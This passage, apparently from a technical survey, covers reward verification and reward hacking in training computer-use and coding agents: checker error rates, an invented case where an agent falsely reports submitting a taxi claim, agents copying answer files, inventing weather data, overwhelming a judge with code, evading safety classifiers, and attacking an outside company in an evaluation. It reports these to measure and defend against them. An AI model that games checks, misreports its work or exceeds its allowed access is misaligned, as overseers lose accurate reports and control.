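Inspecting a machine takes longer than reading a record. VAGEN used 17 steps on average to verify an *OSWorld* run, and the machine can't start the next run until verification is finished. Dai and colleagues report that ProRe costs 6.3 cents per task, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 cents for judges that read the record. At those prices, the 51,200 verdicts of a modest training run would cost about $3,200 with ProRe, compared with $500 to $900 with the other judges. The ProRe figure covers planning the probe and comparing claims, but apparently not the evaluator agent's computing time.

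The number of tokens needed to verify a run also varies. In *Interactive Reward Agent*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a similar verifier and tested it on 321 desktop runs. With GPT-5.5, it was right in 86.9% of cases, compared with 78.5% when the same model saw only the first and last screenshots. The median run took about 15,000 tokens to verify, but the mean was nearly 60,000 because a few inspections were very long. Judging from the two screenshots took about 3,000 tokens.

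A verifier may also fail to find evidence that exists. The verifier of Shi, Wu and colleagues treats a condition as unmet unless it finds explicit proof, and it rejected about 22% of successful runs. When an open model could inspect the machine only with the mouse and keyboard, it recognised far fewer successes than it did from screenshots alone. The researchers suggest that when it couldn't find the evidence, it wrongly concluded that the task had failed. In the taxi example, a verifier that looks in the wrong Receipts folder could reject a valid claim.

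**Some evidence no longer exists when the verifier runs.** It can't inspect a warning that has disappeared or a duplicate claim that the agent has deleted, and it can't recognise an altered hotel claim without a copy of the starting state. The record of the run may still contain some of this evidence, which is a good reason to combine it with inspection, as VAGEN does. Another verifier from October 2026, also called *VeriCUA* (2026), treats the recorded run, the current screen and the stored data as separate sources, and marks each piece of evidence as persistent or temporary.

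A verifier can also change the machine's state by inspecting it. In the Do Not Disturb example, VAGEN had to open a panel containing the switch that the agent had failed to turn on. Accidentally clicking that switch would have completed the task and made the failed run look like a success. VAGEN did misclick during the inspection, opening the wrong menu first and having to close it.

Results from Shi, Wu and colleagues suggest that such changes may not be rare. They ran the scripts after each verifier had finished, so the labels described the machine as the verifier left it. The scripts counted 171 of the 321 runs as successes after judges that only looked at screenshots, and 152 after inspections by the verifier with GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that repeating a run can also give a different result because of timing or the network, so the verifier may not have caused the whole difference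 of 19. Still, a label taken after the inspection may reflect the verifier's actions as well as the agent's. VeriCUA's training avoids this by recording the script's result before the Probe starts.

Prompts are the main protection against unwanted changes. VeriCUA's Probe has instructions not to save, edit or delete anything. Cui and colleagues also used a second model to identify forbidden actions in tests that verify the same final state several times. Neither method makes a harmful action impossible. A program can enforce the restriction more reliably, for example by giving the verifier a copy of the files or a read-only database account. This is harder for anything the verifier can reach only through an application's windows, where the same mouse click may open a record or change it.

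On a disposable virtual machine, the worst result of such a mistake is a wrong reward. On a live account, opening the approver's email marks it as read, and following a link in it might approve the claim. Logging in from a new machine can trigger a security alert or lock the account. If the verifier can't confirm that the first submission went through, it could press Submit again and file a second claim. Cui and colleagues warn of deleted files, altered settings and breaches of privacy, and recommend running such verifiers in isolated environments with limited permissions. For the company's real expense portal, that would mean using an account that can view claims but not submit them, if the portal offers one.

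## What checker errors do to training

Scripts, judges and interactive verifiers all give some wrong verdicts, and the training algorithm uses them in the same way as correct ones. The damage depends partly on how many verdicts are wrong, but more on whether the agent can cause wrong verdicts by behaving in a certain way.

### Errors that strike at random

Suppose an agent completes the taxi claim in a proportion *p* of its runs. The checker wrongly accepts a proportion *a* of the failed runs and wrongly rejects a proportion *b* of the successful ones. A run can then pass in two ways. Either it succeeds and the checker accepts it, which has probability (1 − b)p, or it fails and the checker accepts it anyway, which has probability a(1 − p). A pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, so the expected reward is the sum of the two:

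$$E[r] = (1-b)p + a(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

The first term does not depend on how well the agent works, and it drops out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The second term contains all the reward's information about the agent's work, multiplied by D = 1 − a − b, which is the share of successful runs that pass minus the share of failed runs that pass.

If a + b is below 1, an agent that succeeds more often also gets more reward on average, so the errors weaken the signal but keep its direction. If a + b equals 1, failed runs pass as often as successful ones and the reward is uninformative. If a + b is above 1, failed runs get more reward on average than successful ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on checker errors in language model training, notes that the learning signal is scaled by exactly D when the algorithm only subtracts the mean. Dividing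 by the standard deviation adds a further factor.

D also equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so we can calculate it from published error rates. Claude Opus 4.8 had a balanced accuracy of about 90% on *OSReward*, which gives a D of 0.8. The rules in *AgentRewardBench* rejected 44.1% of successful runs and accepted 4.6% of failed ones, which gives a D of 0.51. An agent could learn from either checker if the errors were random, but finding out which of two methods works better would take roughly 1/D² times as many runs as with a perfect checker, or about four times as many for the *AgentRewardBench* rules.

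Random errors also create updates where there should be none. If all eight runs in a group fail and a = 0.05, the checker has a 34% chance of accepting at least one. If it accepts only one, that run gets an advantage of +2.65. Once the agent is nearly perfect, false rejects penalise successful runs. If all eight runs succeed and b = 0.1, the checker has a 57% chance of rejecting at least one, and if it rejects only one, that run gets −2.65. Over many groups these updates largely cancel, because the errors fall on different kinds of behaviour each time.

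### A shortcut that pays better than honest work

Checker errors don't cancel out if the same behaviour causes them each time. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.1, an agent that attempts the taxi claim honestly and succeeds in 40% of its runs has an expected reward of 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.39. Suppose the agent sometimes leaves the claim as a draft and confidently reports that it submitted it. This never completes the task, but the judge accepts it 60% of the time, so the expected reward is 0.60 and training will make the false report more common.

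The example is plausible. Sun and colleagues concluded that judges tend to accept unfinished tasks because they rely more on the agent's text than on the screen, and an agent can change what it writes during training.

The table shows what happens as the shortcut spreads. The judge itself stays the same throughout.

| Share of runs that use the shortcut | Average reward | Tasks really completed | Failed runs accepted |
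|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.39 | 40% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.39 | 39.6% | 6% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 20% | 39% |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0% | 60% |

The average reward rises by half while the agent loses the ability to do the task. An audit before training would probably miss the problem, because a shortcut that appears in one run in a hundred raises the false-accept rate by only about one percentage point. But during GRPO training, about 8% of groups of eight runs would contain at least one run with the shortcut.

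Within a group, the algorithm gives a false success the same advantage as a real one. Suppose that in a group of eight runs, one submits the claim, another leaves a draft but reports success, and the judge passes only those two. Each gets an advantage of +1.73. If all the honest attempts fail and the judge passes only the run that left a draft, that run gets +2.65. An honest run that the judge wrongly rejects gets the same advantage as the runs that really failed, which is −0.58 when two runs pass and −0.38 when one does.

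The shortcut is most attractive when the agent is weak. With these error rates, honest work earns more than 0.60 once the agent succeeds in over 65% of its runs. A good imitation stage before reinforcement learning could therefore protect against some shortcuts by making the agent competent enough to earn more from honest work. False rejects reduce the reward for honest work. If the checker rejected 44% of successful runs, as the web rules did, honest work with a 40% success rate would earn only about 0.25, and a shortcut that passed a third of the time would earn more.

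False rejects can also depend on what the agent does. The stricter taxi script rejects every claim that an employee files through the monthly report, so an agent trained on it would learn to use the ordinary form. That does little harm if both routes are equally good. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker rejected answers in English and the model learned to answer in Chinese. If the taxi script checks the wrong database and rejects every run, all the rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing from the task.

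### Experiments with deliberately wrong rewards

The survey by Gupta and Joshi collects experiments in which researchers added known errors to a reward and trained a model on it. These experiments use mathematics, programming or other text tasks, and none involves operating software through a screen. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model.

The experiments with random errors mostly support the formula. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad et al., 2026) trained models to write programs and randomly changed the unit tests' verdicts. The models learned more slowly as D fell, learned nothing when D was zero, and got worse when D was negative. At D = 0.3, a model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 without errors. The formula treats the two types of error alike, so this difference suggests that it leaves something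 out.

Some models can learn despite a lot of random error. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, which makes D only 0.2, and a Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30% of questions, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

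Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that the effect of errors also depends on how they are distributed across groups. Reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by at most 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that many groups contain only failures. If all eight rewards in such a group are reversed, they are still equal, but if only one is reversed, training favors that failed attempt over the other seven.

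Errors that a model can trigger do far more damage. Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted wrong answers if they had a particular feature:

- If the feature was the word "python", the share of problems the model solved fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with correct rewards.
- If the feature was opening the answer with "Certainly", the model stopped improving at 64.3%.
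- If the checker accepted the feature only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

The harm grew with how much extra reward the feature brought and how often the model produced it before training. This fits the taxi example, where the shortcut has to occur and has to earn more than honest work.

The same researchers tested whether an occasional accurate reward would help. With a correct checker at every tenth training step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required a correct checker at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the feature. If computer-use agents behaved the same way, human review of a small sample would not be enough to prevent a collapse, and people would have to supply half of the 51,200 verdicts in a modest training run.

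Some checker faults are consistent but give the model nothing to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, C. Zhang (2026) trained on programming tasks whose unit tests let some wrong programs pass. The faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, and the number of wrong programs that passed did not grow during training.

Gupta and Joshi also report a rough accuracy threshold for judges. In one study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Many judges of computer-use runs are less than 92% accurate, yet agents trained with such judges have improved. The threshold probably depends on the task, the model and the kind of error, so applying it to computer use would be unwise.

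An improvement over the starting model is also weak evidence that a reward was accurate. In *Spurious Rewards* (2026), Shao and colleagues gave a Qwen mathematics model random rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already memorised many of the test problems. This result is a good reason to compare models trained with different rewards to one another, and not only to the starting model.

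Several papers from 2026 train computer-use agents with different checkers and compare the results, so Gupta and Joshi's claim that training studies of agentic verification do not yet exist is too strong. But these papers compare whole checkers, which differ in many ways at once, so they can't isolate the effect of a given error rate.

### A model judge against OSWorld's own rules

The closest direct test comes from Wan and colleagues, who trained agents with SeekJudge as the reward and compared them with agents trained on *OSWorld*'s scripts. They used two models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and three groups of tasks covering the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress and the operating system. Each group had 12 to 24 training tasks and 12 to 23 different test tasks. For each model and group, the researchers trained one agent per reward:

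- *OSWorld*'s scripts, which they call the rule-based reward;
- CUAJudge, which reads many screenshots at once;
- OS-Themis, a judge made up of several cooperating model agents;
- SeekJudge, with its score for the whole run plus the average step score.

Each agent trained with GRPO for 75 steps, with eight tasks per step and eight runs per task, for a total of about 4,800 runs, or 200 to 400 attempts at each training task. The researchers tested the agents every 15 steps and averaged the results, so the test figures cover all of training, not just the finished agent. The scripts measured success on both sets of tasks.

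| Reward | Training tasks, both models | Test tasks, UI-TARS | Test tasks, Qwen3-VL | Test tasks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OSWorld*'s rules | 51.4% | 22.9% | 30.2% | 26.5% |
| SeekJudge | 43.9% | 28.0% | 31.6% | 29.8% |
| CUAJudge | 41.6% | 24.5% | 25.1% | 24.8% |
| OS-Themis | 30.2% | 22.5% | 25.6% | 24.1% |

SeekJudge's agents scored 3.3 points higher on the test tasks than the agents trained on the rules, even though the test tasks were scored using those same rules. The agents trained on the rules did best on the training tasks, which Wan and colleagues attribute to their training score being the reward they optimised.

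After hundreds of attempts at the same few tasks, an agent may learn exactly what each script accepts, and little of this transfers to a new task with a different script. That would explain the reversal, although the experiment does not test it. The rules also rejected valid solutions, which could have contributed to the reversal by slowing the agent's learning of general skills.

The standard error of the 3.3-point difference is 1.15, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 5.5 points, so chance variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the difference. But the researchers estimated that variation from only three pairs of repeated runs, and the standard error doesn't account for the choice of tasks. In the operating-system group, a single test task changes the score by 8.3 points. SeekJudge was ahead by 0.9 to 8.4 points in five of the six combinations of model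 and task group, and behind by 2.5 points in the sixth. Estimating the standard error from those six differences instead gives about 1.6.

The advantage was also much larger for UI-TARS (5.1 points) than for Qwen3-VL (1.5 points). On average, SeekJudge was ahead at all five test points, but the agents trained on the rules were still improving steadily, so longer training might have narrowed the difference. This suggests that a good judge can match these rules as a reward, but it is less certain that a judge would beat them on other tasks.

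### Measuring hacking by the gap between two verdicts

During training, Wan and colleagues scored every run twice, once with the reward the agent was learning from and once with *OSWorld*'s rules. Both pass rates should rise if the agent is getting better at the tasks, but the judge's should rise faster if the agent is learning to satisfy the judge without getting better at them. The table gives the changes in Qwen3-VL's pass rates over the 75 steps, in percentage points, averaged over the three groups of tasks.

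| Reward | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise in the rules' pass rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OSWorld*'s rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

The pass rate of agents trained with CUAJudge rose by 30.1 points when CUAJudge scored the runs, but by only 5.1 points when the rules did. At the start, CUAJudge's pass rate was 7.4 points lower than the rules' pass rate, and by the end it was 17.7 points higher. The judge had not changed, so the agents must have changed their behaviour in ways that produced more runs that CUAJudge passed and the rules failed.

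The formula for random errors can't explain this. If *a* and *b* stay fixed, the judge's pass rate rises by D times the rise in real success, and D is never more than 1. If we take the rules as the measure of real success, the 5.1-point rise should have raised CUAJudge's pass rate by at most 5.1 points. Its error rates must therefore have changed during training, as they do in the taxi example when the shortcut spreads.

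Even for SeekJudge, the rules did not confirm about a third of the rise. OS-Themis had the smallest difference, but averaged over both models, agents trained with it did no better on the test tasks than those trained with CUAJudge. OS-Themis was strict throughout, with a pass rate 16.9 points below the rules' at the start and 13.9 points below at the end. A strict judge may be hard to exploit but still give agents little to learn from, because it fails many runs that deserve a pass.

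The measure can overstate hacking, because some of the runs that only the judge accepted may have been valid solutions that the rules wrongly rejected. For CUAJudge, the poor test results make this unlikely to explain most of the 25 points, although the same rules scored those tests. The measure is also zero by construction for the agents trained on the rules, so it can't show whether they were exploiting faults in the scripts. The researchers would have needed a second checker, such as SeekJudge or a person, to score those agents' runs.

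### The rule labels inside SeekJudge

SeekJudge was not fully independent of the rules, because Wan and colleagues had calibrated its scores on runs labelled by *OSWorld*'s scripts. The small calibration model takes only five general scores as input, such as how much of the task is complete. These inputs don't identify the task, so the model could hardly have memorised the requirements of individual scripts.

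The researchers tested how much SeekJudge depends on labels from its own training environment by fitting a version to three judge benchmarks instead and using it to train UI-TARS on the Impress tasks. The agent scored 36.5% on the test tasks, compared with 38.8% when trained with the usual version and 30.4% when trained with the rules. This supports the claim that SeekJudge doesn't need labels from its own training environment. However, this version still used some rule labels, because one of the three benchmarks, OmniGUIRewardBench, takes its labels from scripts. The test also covered only one combination of agent and tasks, the one in which SeekJudge had its largest advantage.

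CUAJudge and OS-Themis were not fitted this way and returned only a pass or a fail, so some of SeekJudge's lead over them may come from the form of its reward. Its lead over the rules on the Impress tasks does not seem to depend on that form, because the agents trained on its pass or fail alone (35.9%) and on its continuous score without step scores (33.6%) also did better than the agent trained on the rules.

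### Other training comparisons from 2026

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, trained a small web agent on live websites, where no script could check the result. They tried three judges. GPT-4.1 cost about $545 for the 43,200 verdicts of a typical training run. The other two were open models with eight billion parameters. The researchers had trained one on GPT-4.1's verdicts and used the other, Qwen3-VL-8B, without that training.

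The agent averaged 52.0% on three web benchmarks before reinforcement learning. It reached 68.4% with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 68.3% with the trained open judge, though the open judge led to a score 5.2 points lower on one benchmark and 4.7 points higher on another. With the untrained judge, the agent earned higher rewards during training but did substantially worse in evaluation. Yang and colleagues call this clear reward hacking, and it is the same pattern as in the taxi example.

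A gap between training reward and evaluation success can have a cause other than judge errors. When Yang and colleagues reused each batch of runs for three rounds of updates instead of two, training reward stayed high while evaluation success peaked early and then fell. They attribute this to updating the agent too often on old runs. A developer who notices such a gap should therefore inspect the runs before concluding that the judge caused it.

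A lenient judge does not always cause trouble. In He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-CUA*, the agent proposed several possible next actions for the same screen, and a model judged which of them would advance the task. The researchers compared two such judges with a rule that accepted an action only if it matched the one taken in an earlier successful run. All three trained on the same screens:

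| Step reward | Success on WebVoyager |
|---|---|
| None (the original agent) | 27.5% |
| Match with the earlier action | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B as judge | 36.6% |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 36.8% |

The small Qwen judge accepted over 70% of the proposed actions and GPT-5-mini about half, yet the agents trained with them ended up almost equally good. He and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's comparison of rewards within a group. If a judge overrates every action by the same amount, the group's mean reward rises by that amount too, so the error cancels out, like the constant *a* in the formula.

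An untrained Qwen judge worked in *PRO-CUA* but failed in *OpenWebRL*. One plausible reason is that the *PRO-CUA* judge compared single clicks or keystrokes with a screenshot, while the *OpenWebRL* judge also read the agent's final answer, which gives an agent more opportunity to learn persuasive wording.

The comparison with the rule also doesn't show how the judges would compare with a script that checks the final state, because the rule matches single actions and penalises any other valid route. The judges led the rule by only about 2 points. Success rose to 42.4% when He and colleagues also used screens from failed runs, which the rule can't score, so the judge's main benefit seems to be that it makes more data usable. GPT-5 decided whether the finished agents had succeeded, and it may share some preferences with the judges used in training.

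False accepts seemed to harm training in *GSAR* (2026), a paper on training phone agents. The paper compares its own reward with StepCritic, a judge of individual steps that rejected few correct steps but accepted many wrong ones. StepCritic's rewards were too high during training, and the agents trained on them were less stable and less reliable than those trained on GSAR's reward.

Making a judge more consistent can also help. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) replaced a single overall judgement with a list of small conditions, each tied to a particular screenshot, and judged every run five times. Its phone agent's success rate rose from 72.5% to 77.4%. The report attributes the gain to more accurate measurement of the same goal, but the judge also became stricter, because the old procedure could pass a run that met any one of several conditions and the new one requires all of them.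 Repeating a judgement removes only random errors, so it doesn't help when the judge misreads a screenshot the same way every time.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, the reward formula can be turned around. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, replace the judge's verdict *r* with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

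With a = 0.05 and b = 0.1, a pass from the judge gets a reward of 1.12 and a fail gets −0.06. Averaged over the judge's errors, the reward is exactly 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed run.

Their judge was a small open model that read only the instruction and the final screenshot. They estimated its error rates separately for macOS, Windows and Linux on tasks kept out of training. They then trained agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a second model to predict the expected reward instead of comparing runs in a group. The best results came from training a separate agent for each system with corrected rewards:

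| Benchmark | Before training | With corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| *OSWorld* | 28.3% | 43.2% |

On average, the corrected rewards added 12.6 points to the original agent's success rate and were 5.1 points better than the judge's raw verdicts.

The training gains are encouraging for such a simple judge, but it is unclear why the correction itself should add five points. For any one operating system, it replaces every pass with one fixed number and every fail with another, so it never changes which of two runs gets the higher reward. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO's normalisation would completely cancel a correction of this kind. Under PPO, the correction can make the updates larger and give failed runs a slightly negative reward. Training on raw verdicts with a higher learning rate would show whether the larger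 updates explain the gain.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates don't depend on what the agent does. In the taxi example, it raises the average reward for honest work from 0.39 to 0.40 and the reward for the false report from 0.60 to 0.65.

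## Reward hacking observed in agents, and the defences tried

The example of a judge accepting a false report about a taxi claim is invented, but agents have found similar shortcuts in real training and testing. Most documented cases involve agents that write code or call software functions directly. Reports about agents that work through a screen are rarer and less detailed.

### Code in place of an answer

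One of the clearest cases from training comes from Meta's *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of 1,120 tasks on a simulated phone with apps for messages, email, calendars and shopping. The agent operates the apps through tool calls, which are structured commands such as "send this message", rather than through a screen. People wrote a reference list of actions for each task, and the checker compares every agent action that changes something against that list. Identifiers must match exactly, and a language model judges whether free text is equivalent to the reference.

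When Froger and colleagues used an early version of this checker as a reward, the agent learned to exploit it in search tasks, where the only action to compare is the agent's final message to the user. In one task, the agent had to find the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. The judge accepted a message that announced a result but, instead of naming a contact, continued with a long string of template code full of conditions and counters. The code became more complex during training, and the researchers conclude that it overwhelmed the judge.

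The defence was an added check on the style of the agent's text, worded to apply to any task. In follow-up training, this stopped the exploit and prevented further hacking. The account is brief and gives no rates, so it is hard to tell how much training the repaired checker would withstand.

On 450 hand-labelled runs, the finished checker had a precision of 99% and a recall of 95%, while a language model given all the criteria in a single prompt had a precision of 53%. But those runs came from various models attempting the benchmark, not from an agent that had learned during training what the checker would accept. Froger and colleagues also tested the checker on deliberately altered reference solutions, but this test has the same limits as other corruption tests.

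A judge can also give undeserved credit when no agent is trying to fool it. Shi and colleagues had a judge score the reference version of a financial memo, but their software passed the judge only the memo's text and tables, without the charts. The judge marked the items about the charts as correct while stating that it could not verify them. After the researchers added a model that reads images, the judge failed another memo because one bar in a chart showed a gain instead of a loss. If a judge gives credit for material it can't read, training will favour producing such material.

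For agents that use a screen, the evidence of reward hacking in training is mostly indirect. For example, Yang and colleagues and Wan and colleagues each found gaps between a judge's rewards and a separate evaluation, but these gaps don't show how the agents earned the extra reward.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Shi and colleagues describe an agent that had to write two financial risk reports. It skipped the analysis, used a text-extraction tool to open the file with the expected answers, and copied them word for word. Both reports passed. The task was meant for computer-use agents, but the copying did not depend on the graphical interface. They don't say whether the agent did this in training or in a test.

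They also describe checks that give a blank template more than 80% of the points, accept an unstructured list of numbers in place of a table, or reward text copied from the instruction. Unlike the copied reports, these examples show what a check would accept rather than what an agent did. Reports of "reward hacking" often mix the two. Wang and colleagues, for instance, use the term for faulty checks that their pipeline rejected before any agent could exploit them.

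The table separates three claims about the taxi task.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The check is weak | A bad result that the check accepts | A tester puts a blank taxi.pdf in the folder and the script returns 1 |
| The pass is undeserved | A run that passed without properly doing the task | The agent prints the page too early, saves a blank file and passes |
| The agent exploited the check deliberately | An undeserved pass, with evidence that the agent chose the shortcut and that it affected the score | The agent writes that printing failed but any file with the right name will do, saves an empty one and passes |

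A tester can establish the first claim without running an agent. For the last claim, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, a study by another team at Scale AI, requires evidence of a concrete mechanism, intent, and relevance to the grade. The study counts an act as intentional, without implying anything about what the agent experiences, if the record shows the agent knowingly choosing the mechanism or if the act is deceptive in itself.

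Two cases from evaluations of tool-calling agents show how the study separates undeserved passes from deliberate reward hacking. In one, an agent fetched an article about famous artworks and received only the opening sentence, but claimed that the article ranked a certain work seventeenth. The study counts this as an undeserved pass because nothing shows that the claim exploited a weakness in the grading. In the other, a request for historical weather data returned an error, and the agent invented three temperatures, attributed them to Japan's weather agency and used one in the graded calculation. The study counts this as deliberate because the agent had seen the error and still presented the figures as official records.

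This standard is sensible for accusing an agent of cheating, but it probably misses some cases, because an agent that takes the same shortcut without writing down a reason may get the milder label. Shi and colleagues recommend repairing a weak check and flagging the run when an agent cheated. They also recommend never treating a weak check alone as proof of cheating.

### How often passes were undeserved

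*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* applied these labels to 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. All the runs come from evaluations, mainly of coding, terminal work and tool calls, and the study describes none of them as screen-driven. Each run went through the same steps:

1. A program scanned the record for warning signs, such as access to files used in grading.
2. A language model labelled the pass as legitimate, undeserved or deliberately exploited.
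3. A second model tried to overturn that label.
4. If the two disagreed, another model decided. This changed 7.9% of the verdicts.

Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed on 31, and the models' labels matched all 31. This match is encouraging, but it covers only the runs that people found easy to agree on.

The highest rates come from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. The percentages below are shares of the tasks that the model passed, counting only tasks that allow comparison between models from the same company.

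| Model | Tasks compared | Deliberate exploitation | Other undeserved passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% | 4% |

The most common exploit was unauthorised use of a reference solution that the agent could still access. GPT-5.1 Codex shows why the two columns should stay separate. About 30% of its passes were undeserved, but almost none of them showed deliberate exploitation, so the right fix would have been stricter tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, removing the reference solutions was more urgent.

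The fall in the newest models is harder to interpret. The researchers did not give all models the same access to the network and to old versions of the code, so some of the newer agents may have had fewer opportunities to break the rules. They explicitly decline to attribute the fall to better alignment. Fable 5.1 also passed fewer tasks than Fable 5, but they rule this out as the explanation for its lower rate, because Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that both passed. The rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 might have looked even larger with equal attempts, because Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and a single violation was enough to count.

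An average over all five benchmarks is not very informative because it depends mostly on how many SWE-bench Pro tasks the researchers included. Counting each model's passed tasks separately gives 3,391 passes, of which 196 (5.8%) involved deliberate exploitation and 117 (3.5%) were undeserved for other reasons. SWE-bench Pro accounts for 138 of the 196 exploitation cases but only 458 of the passes. On the other four benchmarks together, the rate of deliberate exploitation was 2.0%.

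### Why there is no general rate

Case reports don't show how common reward hacking is. If we know that one agent copied two risk reports, we still don't know how many other agents had access to the same file and ignored it. People are also more likely to publish a striking exploit than ordinary runs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated such a case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and found that agents in a cyber evaluation had attacked an outside company, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

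Even a properly measured rate of reward hacking can vary widely with the benchmark. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) ran the same four models on two existing reward-hacking benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the written requirements, the models hacked 78 to 100% of the impossible tasks. On EvilGenie, they hacked at most 2%. Neither result measures how often the models would exploit a check during ordinary office work.

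*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit that instructed three frontier models to look for exploits in 1,860 terminal tasks. They found one in about a fifth of the tasks. This is useful evidence of weak checks, but an agent without that instruction might not use most of these exploits.

Rates from real use can also mislead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions within the company involved an attempt to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic says the model made these attempts to finish the user's task. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long run can contain hundreds. If each run had 300 completions and at most one such attempt, 0.01% of completions would correspond to 3% of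 runs.

Measured rates for graphical interfaces do exist, though they are few. According to *Reward Hacking*, a web summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave its models impossible tasks as a test, some in a graphical interface and some in code:

| Model and instruction | Graphical interface | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, no warning against hacking | 13.3% | 37.5% |
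| Claude Mythos Preview, warned against hacking | 3.8% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no warning against hacking | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, warned against hacking | 31.6% | 37.5% |

Both models hacked less often in the graphical tasks, but that may reflect the tasks rather than the interface. The warning reduced hacking in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, the warning was followed by more hacking from Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, which could be chance if the set of tasks was small. Hacking is more likely on impossible tasks than on ordinary ones because there is no honest way to pass them.

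Good behaviour in a terminal may not carry over to a graphical interface. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports that, in Anthropic's pilot tests, Opus 4.6 assisted with some kinds of misuse through a graphical interface that were absent or much rarer in text conversations. Anthropic concluded that its usual alignment training is probably less effective there. The tests covered harmful requests from users, not reward hacking, but the same gap could affect both.

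### Planting a loophole to measure its use

Researchers can count exploits reliably by building a shortcut into the task and recording whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced this method, first with text games. Roth and colleagues applied it to 89 terminal tasks. They put the reference solution and the tests in a folder on the agent's machine, and a program logged every attempt to read or change those files, so no judge had to interpret the run.

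Five models attempted the tasks under five different instructions, in 2,225 evaluation runs without a graphical interface. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of its runs. A general request to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and an order not to access solutions or tests reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% without a warning to 59.8% with the general request, and was still 16.3% when the instruction specifically forbade reading the folder.

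A general warning is the realistic defence against a loophole nobody has noticed, but it removed only about half of the accesses for GPT-5.6 Sol. A specific prohibition works better, but a developer who knows about the loophole can close it instead. Agents can also interpret a prohibition narrowly. One model that was told not to read the folder's contents reasoned that it might still be allowed to run the files.

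Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound, because an agent may exploit something other than the planted files. But as a measure of deliberate exploitation, the rates could also be too high. The note in the folder says that the folder contains solutions and tests but doesn't forbid opening them, so an agent that looks inside breaks no explicit rule unless it was given a further instruction. In one run without such an instruction, Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. Opening a file also doesn't prove that its contents affected the score. The runs in which the agent ignored an explicit order are stronger evidence of intent.

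The same method could work for the taxi task, for example with a completed claim form in a folder marked as the examiner's. On a desktop, the log would have to distinguish the agent's file accesses from those of the file manager, which may open files by itself to draw previews. A trap also only measures whether the agent takes one particular shortcut, and doesn't prevent it from taking others. If a developer penalised every access during training, the agent might learn only to avoid that folder, so some traps would have to be kept out of training.

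### Keeping the answers and the grader out of reach

To keep agents from copying the answer file, *Multi-step SWE*, which tests coding agents, runs the agent's program under an account that can neither read the expected outputs nor write the reward. Before calculating the score, the checker also stops any process the agent left running. For a computer-use agent, the reference files and the checking script could stay on another machine, and the checker could copy the agent's work out after the run.

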